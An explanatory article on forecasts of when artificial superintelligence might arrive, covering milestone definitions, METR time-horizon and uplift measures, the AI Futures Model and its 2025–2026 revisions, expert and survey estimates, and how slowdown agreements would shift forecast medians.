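# Forecasts of Artificial Superintelligence and Whether Agreements Could Change Its Timing

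## What the forecasts are about and how they are made

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI companies, academic researchers, professional forecasters and independent research groups have published estimates of when somebody might build it, ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some researchers think nobody can give a date. Much of the spread comes from real disagreement about how AI progresses. The rest comes from forecasting different kinds of AI, quoting different points of a probability distribution, or making different assumptions about whether companies and governments will deliberately slow AI development.

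### The ladder of milestones

The older and looser term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Every forecaster draws the line somewhere else. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, has more or less given up on the word. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) its members define narrower milestones, roughly in the order in which they expect AI to pass them. These are the four that matter most:

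| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
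| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's later posts define the lower two by what a company would choose to do. An Automated Coder can still depend on people to decide which experiments to run and what to learn from them, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has research taste, but it need not be good at law or medicine.

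Under the group's working definition, an ASI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 at some job and the best person alive scored 150, an ASI would have to score 250. The group admits that its conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything is very rough, so its dates for the higher capability levels deserve less trust than its dates for the lower ones.

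Readers can easily mistake a date for one capability level for a date for another. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in the headline of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027, but their forecast for that year was of SAR. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI, the next level up but still short of ASI, by the end of 2027 ranged from 35% to 65%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, sees a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but he counts either SAR or TED-AI and warns against treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He also points out that people who talk about "timelines" may not be referring to a capability. Some mean the first large effect on the physical world, and others mean the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

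Surveys of researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI does not fit neatly on the ladder. It requires capable robots, which ASI does not, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. But it does not require outperforming the best experts by a wide margin, as ASI does.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses a four-part definition of AGI. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, argues that this definition is both too strict and too lax. A system must have general robotic skills to qualify, although robotics lags behind the rest of AI. But it could qualify without being able to work independently for long stretches or produce a new scientific insight, abilities that most remote jobs and most research would require.

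### Two measures of progress

Arguments over dates often use two measures. One is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Its 80% horizon, the length it completes in 80% of attempts, is shorter. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works.

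The method has known weaknesses. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects that the people METR timed on the longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a computer can mark as pass or fail favour tidy tasks, so the charts overstate how well AI can do messy real-world work.

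The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, so that models of different generations can be compared on one scale. Forecasters use it mainly to measure how fast AI capabilities are improving. In late 2026, METR researchers studying the AI company Anthropic compared its ECI gains since October 2025 with those of the preceding year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that they estimated the recent pace at about twice the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index does not indicate which score would amount to superintelligence, so forecasters have to set that threshold by judgement.

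### Medians, modes and percentiles

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns a share of the total probability to each possible arrival date. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. The 25th and 75th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster sees a 25% and a 75% chance, so half of the probability lies between them. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, so their 25th percentile was 2029 and their median was 2033.

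The late end of the distribution is usually much longer than the early end, since arrival cannot come before today but could come in fifty years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. His 90th percentile was more than fifty years after his median, while his 10th was five years before it. He has since moved to much earlier dates.

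This lopsidedness pulls the median away from the mode, which is the single most likely date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario told in dated episodes, is the best-known case of readers confusing the two. Many took the title as the authors' central estimate. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of them had already written at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing and that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post added that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the authors thought there was about a four-in-five chance that things would go more slowly.

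### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to ask people, but it is hard to decide whom to ask. 80,000 Hours looks at five groups and finds fault with all of them. The leaders of AI companies see the next models before anyone else, but they also need to raise money, which may bias their forecasts. Published AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, and their answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In one 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The other three groups are the Metaculus crowd, a panel of "superforecasters" with strong records on political events, and Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who have thought harder about AI. All three earned their reputations on near-term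 questions, and their skill may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

Another approach is to extrapolate a measurable trend, such as AI revenue. The AI Futures Project estimates that frontier companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that this figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued for six more years, revenue would reach about $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but also calls it a bit silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off and nobody knows what level of revenue would signal AGI.

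Extrapolating the time horizon has the same problem. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the threshold for an Automated Coder was a one-month horizon at 80% reliability or a hundred years. The shape of the curve matters about as much. In his December 2025 forecast, replacing a steepening curve with a plain exponential pushed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder five years later.

Forecasters can also model the inputs to AI progress: computing power, researchers' labour, and the efficiency of the algorithms. They estimate how much of these inputs a given milestone requires, then project when the inputs will reach that level. Early versions based the requirement on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040, so the method can give dates decades apart even when the same person uses it. Later models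 add a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research, which makes the inputs grow faster.

In practice, forecasters combine these approaches. The AI Futures Project takes its threshold from a trend, models the inputs, and runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a distribution. Its members say that data support only some of those values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved the forecast to mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

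Many forecasts of superintelligence first estimate a date for AGI or an earlier milestone, then estimate the time from there to superintelligence, which forecasters often call the takeoff. Lifland, for example, forecast a date for the Automated Coder and gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within one year and a 60% chance within three. Splitting the question makes sense because the two steps have different evidence. Researchers have measured AI's coding ability over time, but nobody has yet observed AI taking over all of its own development.

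Adding the median gap to the median date gives only a rough answer, because both distributions are skewed and the two quantities may be correlated. In the group's simulations, an early first step tended to be followed by a short gap. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because if the first step comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the gap could be extremely short. So two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree by many years about when superintelligence will.

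### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone could therefore accept every number in it and still expect SAR well after 2027, because they expect governments or companies to cause such a slowdown. An unconditional forecast already includes the chance of one.

Forecasts on public sites are harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) wondered in *FP! Week In Review #43* why AGI dates on Metaculus and the prediction market Kalshi kept getting later despite so much news of rapid progress. He suggested that forecasters might have been accounting for "paced development", deliberate limits on how fast frontier AI advances. He offered this only as a theory, and there are other explanations. But if he is right, anyone who adds a few years to a Metaculus date for a possible agreement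 is counting the same slowdown twice.

An invented example shows how far an agreement might move a date. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence, without a slowdown, at 15% by 2027, 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 (her median) and 70% by 2034, with straight lines between those points. She also sees a 30% chance of an agreement that would delay the whole curve by five years. Her overall chance for any year is then 0.7 times the no-slowdown figure for that year plus 0.3 times the no-slowdown figure for five years earlier.

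| Year | No slowdown | Five-year delay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| 2032 | 60% | 15% | 46.5% |
| 2033 | 65% | 25% | 53% |

The overall probability now passes 50% in about mid-2032, so the median moves back from 2030 to then. This shift is larger than the average delay of a year and a half (30% of five years) because her curve rises slowly after 2030, so the probability lost to the delay takes longer to recover. Her 25th percentile moves only from 2028 to late 2028.

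Even if the agreement would stop development for good, a 30% chance of it happening would still leave her with a 49% chance of superintelligence by 2034. By the same arithmetic, a 30% chance of a partnership that brings superintelligence one year sooner would move her median forward by less than two months. The example also somewhat overstates the effect of agreements, because it assumes they could delay even an arrival in 2027, when there would hardly be time to negotiate one.

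### The arrangements, and a confusing name

Several kinds of arrangement might shift a date in this way. In a commercial partnership, one firm supplies an AI developer with chips, data centres or money, which if anything brings the date forward. Companies can also pledge to hold back, alone or together. Pethokoukis noted that by August 2026 more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help them "deliberately pace the frontier". Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A third kind is an accord between companies and a government. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed one on 29 September 2026.

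Agreements between states range from a treaty that limits AI development to a hotline for accidents. Most of what states have signed or discussed so far has little to do with when superintelligence might arrive. Shortly before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from coercion, smuggling and theft. The emergency channel for AI incidents that American and Chinese officials had discussed in September was not yet working, according to VOA (2026).

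VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, described the subject of that declaration as "super intelligence" supply chains, but the phrase did not refer to AI that outperforms the best humans. On the day of the company accord, Trump also signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's term for all AI. The order's definition, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it would seem to include spam filters.

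Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that the term was likely to be confused with the one researchers use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, so the wording may change again. An American document from after September 2026 with "super intelligence" in its title may therefore be about chip exports, chatbots or government purchasing, and readers can tell only from its contents whether it is relevant to ASI.

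## The view that superintelligence could arrive by 2028

Most people who think superintelligence could arrive by 2028 argue that AI could speed up its own development. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better AI that can then do more of the work. If that loop gets strong enough, several years of progress could happen in one. The argument requires today's systems to be close to automating AI research, but not to superintelligence, which would take a much broader range of abilities.

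The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he thought it was the best existing model of AI research automation. He added that he did not trust it very much, but that he trusted no other single method more.

### How the model reaches an Automated Coder

The model assumes that an AI system's capability depends only on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with three times as much computing power, and its new algorithms need only a third as much to get the same result, its effective compute rises ninefold. In the August 2026 version, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model starts at 161 points, with the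 score rising by 15 points a year.

They project the computing power from outside the model, and they expect its growth to slow as companies run into limits on chips, money and energy. Software efficiency comes from research, and this is where the feedback loop enters. Research effort is the number of experiments a company can run, multiplied by how much its research taste gets out of each one. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, the model's rule is:

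dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by S shows that software efficiency grows at a percentage rate of R/S^β. If β were 1, a company whose software had become twice as efficient would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The forecast depends heavily on how much of that extra effort AI can supply.

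The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. Nobody has built one, so the forecasters extrapolate from something they can measure. They originally used METR's time horizon, extending its trend to the task length they judged an Automated Coder would need to handle.

The forecast date depends heavily on two judgements, the required task length and the doubling time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his required length from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In the same update, the AI Futures Project shortened its doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the measurements using more tasks,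 showed a faster trend than the older version.

There is decent evidence that the trend sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revised figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which means growth of roughly tenfold a year. METR's original estimate was seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

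Time horizons are harder to interpret outside METR's tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's own set, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies. Redwood did not think this second gap was growing quickly, but Naam thinks it is. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would imply. If he is right, an Automated Coder requires a longer horizon on METR's tests than the forecasters have assumed.

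Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to share some of these doubts. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

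The forecast's weak point is its starting value for AI uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. An earlier METR study also found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The paper argues that a constant bias would distort the level but not the trend, and that Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This is a fair point, provided that growing enthusiasm did not inflate the staff's later estimates.

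The remaining method uses revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI developer's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the capabilities index. The update extends that relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, the update assumes slower growth than the recent tenfold a year.

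All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. I would not read much into the agreement, because he chose the uncertain numbers in all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed. They also disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

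### From automated coding to superintelligence

With an Automated Coder, a company could set up experiments almost as fast as it thought of them. Its supply of chips to run them would still be limited, so choosing the right experiments would matter more.

In the model, AI's research taste improves steadily as effective compute grows. Once AI is better than the weakest human researchers, it replaces them, then the next weakest, and so on. A company gains little from replacing its worst researchers, but gains more as AI overtakes the better ones. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when it matches the best. The gap between the median researcher and the best one therefore matters, and all three authors estimate that the best gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median.

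That distance may already be shrinking. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems on research taste. The results suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans on tasks with checkable answers, and both he and Lifland drew on this work to estimate how fast AI's taste improves. The results may not apply to choices that nobody can check for months.

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement after SAR without more chips depends on how quickly its research taste improves compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is measured by β. If research taste grows in proportion to effective compute raised to some power k, and the supply of chips is fixed, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(k−β). When k is larger than β, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. When k is smaller,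 each doubling takes longer, and progress keeps slowing until the company gets more chips.

The team does not know whether each doubling will take more or less time than the last. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the median case was a fizzle, in which each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as the team had assumed for *AI 2027*. Research taste alone therefore usually failed to produce an intelligence explosion, even in a model from the group best known for predicting one. More chips can still get AI to superintelligence, but that takes longer.

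The model then converts skill at AI research into general skill to estimate dates for TED-AI and ASI. Lifland raised the chance of ASI within three years of an Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. But in August the team realised that the model had been applying each new algorithm instantly, when a company has to train a new system to benefit from it. Correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also suspected that real research has delays that no one has thought to include in the equations, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

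### The November 2026 update

Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and on 5 November 2026 a METR report attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The report made the case for 2027 much stronger. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which more productive employees do not create. Lifland and colleagues estimated that a 1.7-fold acceleration put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

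They published their forecast of SAR in 2027 five days later and warned that their haste might have let in some errors. They had used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Date for SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up research |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace |
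| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each extra index point adds more uplift than the last |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over the company's research tasks at the recent rate |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially |

Two of the methods give two dates each. For research taste, one date uses single best guesses and the other allows for uncertainty in them. For uplift per index point, the date depends on when the acceleration began. If the staff surveys are accurate, some of the acceleration was already present a year ago, and the trend leads to December. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole rise happened in twelve months, and the steeper trend leads to July. The authors also cite a growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a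 year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

The model's date is based only on runs of an existing simulation in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. It is the earliest date for two reasons. First, AI usually already had good research taste in these runs. In the median run, it matched a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher starting point than the simple research-taste method uses. Second, these runs let AI keep accelerating the research that improves it, whereas the simple method holds the pace constant.

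Adding a second condition, that the acceleration had been 1.2-fold in May, pushed the date later. This was because in most of the runs that met only the November condition, the acceleration had risen faster than from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months.

I would give the February 2027 date the least weight of the five. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%. An unlikely outcome may simply have occurred, but there is a good chance that the model is wrong, in which case the surviving runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for such a mistake, described their analysis as highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusion. The date is close enough that the forecast can soon be checked.

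The other four dates are less fragile because they mostly extend recent trends and ignore any further acceleration, which makes them conservative in one respect. But they are not independent of each other, because they all rely heavily on what one company, Anthropic, has measured or reported about itself. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overstate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early.

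The authors were less sure that TED-AI would also arrive before 2028 (35–65%). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she observed that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 report, one of the most influential forecasts in the field, gave a median of 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

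### How the forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and depicted the whole passage from automated coding to superintelligence taking place during 2027. Kokotajlo's median, already a year later than the story at its launch, kept slipping, and by the end of 2025 he had the Automated Coder in 2030. Then he turned round:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
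|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025, his median forecast for SAR, the harder milestone, was 2031. In August 2026 he moved it to about the end of 2028, and in November to 2027. Lifland moved his from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision.

In 2025 the forecasts shifted to later dates, mostly because the forecasters found mistakes. With Lifland's median settings, the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* predicted the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug made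 the early speed-ups too large. Another year came from recognising that research needs computing power for experiments as well as people. The remaining two came from slower assumed growth in computing power and staff, and from new estimates of how time horizons would develop.

The moves to earlier dates in 2026 had more to do with events. New models kept up the fast trend in time horizons, sales of coding tools grew quickly, and then the METR report came out. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that the benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, because companies had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate for long. The slowdown had not come by November 2026.

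The team also checks its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse indicator. By August they put the pace at 70–90%, and a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

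The scenario's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", which the authors reasonably count as a success. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips in mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The public also paid less attention to AI than the scenario had implied, at least in the survey the authors had chosen as their measure.

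The most awkward result concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research, which the whole argument for an intelligence explosion depends on. In August 2026 this measure was far behind the authors' other measures, partly, they explained, because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. Three months later they concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This is probably because nobody could measure the speed-up well in August, not because the world changed that much by November. The speed-up is still hard to measure.

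The AI Futures Project's central date has moved by years within months. Some movement is healthy, because a good forecaster would take the events of 2026 into account. The project subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The team had also published wide ranges. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070, so he had never ruled out an early date.

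But that defence is only partly convincing. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027. In November he thought the harder milestone, SAR, would probably arrive in 2027. If his August probabilities had been right, he should rarely have needed to change them so much in three months. Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast had a related problem. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to shift his forecast earlier once he knew more. Forecasters who already expect to revise in a particular direction should usually do so immediately.

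The group's model has erred in both directions. It was too fast in 2025, and the corrected version was too slow in 2026, at least on the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Adding a standard number of years therefore would not fix the November forecast. It is sensible to treat any particular month as uncertain and to expect the next forecast to move again. Lifland and Kokotajlo would probably not object, since they have always said that many of the model's inputs are guesses.

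In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the METR report should not have surprised anyone who had been listening to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that many people were now making changes they should have made months earlier. He was more cautious than the AI Futures Project about the current state of AI. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and said that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

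### Paul Christiano and the leaders of AI companies

Paul Christiano reached a similar view without the simulation. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute, and helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible. In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the probability of superintelligence within one year at "something like maybe a 1/3 chance", on the current trajectory and "if we do not slow". He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That definition is at least as demanding as TED-AI, so his forecast is not far from the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range.

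The condition matters because Christiano wants companies to slow down and hopes they will. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks he gave the same month, he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a probability of an AI takeover, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion. I see no reason to think the date of superintelligence is easier to estimate. His forecast is still useful as the judgement of someone who knows the technology well, but it does not independently confirm the AI Futures Model, because he was reacting to much of the same news. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave both the interview and the lectures in a personal capacity.

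People who forecast much later dates still consider superintelligence by 2028 possible. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought either probability was high enough to justify a serious plan.

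Leaders of AI companies have been giving early dates for longer than most people. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, meaning by 2030. By late 2025, the earliest dates suggested by people at Anthropic and OpenAI were 2027 and 2028. Most of these dates were for AGI or something like it, rather than superintelligence.

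Anthropic gives the most specific date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it as vague and lacking earlier milestones to check. The post tries to make the prediction testable and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. Even the November forecasts do not really support it, since in most of them SAR does not arrive until the second half of 2027, and Anthropic's "powerful AI" sounds closer to TED-AI.

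Early dates suit companies that need to raise money and hire staff. In November 2026, in the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Cotra thought, based on METR's evidence, that the company had already met that threshold. An outside investigation has broadly supported Anthropic's account of how fast its research is now going, but this does not mean its dates for powerful AI are right.

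The commercial motive also does not explain everything that people at these companies say. According to the AI Futures Project, some of their researchers give the same early dates in private, and by April 2026 had been reaffirming them more strongly. The group gives this only a little weight, because plenty of other researchers expect things to take longer. It counts the private forecasts at all because, if nobody inside the companies believed an Automated Coder could arrive by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it would not.

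## What surveys of researchers and forecasting panels expect

AI researchers and forecasters with strong track records mostly expect slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Their median dates for AGI or something like it range from the early 2030s to 2050, though one wording of the question gives a median close to 2100. Very few of them have given a date for superintelligence, because survey organizers rarely ask for one.

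In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. They asked when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon after that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. That is a much slower takeoff than Lifland expects, even though he starts counting from a lower milestone, the Automated Coder.

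### AI Impacts' four surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Her team contacts people who have recently published in leading AI venues. These were initially NeurIPS and ICML, and the team added four more in 2023. The researchers are mainly asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, will be feasible. They are also asked when machines could take over every occupation.

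| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The year by which researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Another team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, some of whom had answered in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported no significant difference from the earlier results. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) still gave 2059. ChatGPT came out a few months later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), based on a survey from autumn 2023, gave 2047, twelve years earlier than the previous estimate, and the date moved another five years earlier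 in the next round. The expected wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

AI Impacts collected the latest figures in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. The respondents therefore did not know about the developments that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their forecasts in 2026. After two large shifts toward earlier dates, a new survey would probably give a date before 2042, though nobody can say how much earlier.

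For the HLMI dates, the team also asks respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". It is unclear whether an international ban on training large models would count as such a disruption. Some respondents may have excluded a ban from their estimates, which would make 2042 closer to a forecast that assumes no slowdown than to an unconditional one.

The 2042 date is the middle of a wide distribution. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so even the broad population of researchers considered very early dates possible three years before METR's report on Anthropic.

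### How thousands of answers become one date

The 2047 result is an aggregate of many answers, and no respondent needs to have given that year. Grace's team gives half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks in which year the chance of HLMI will reach each one. It gives the other half three dates, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and asks how likely HLMI is by each. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings.

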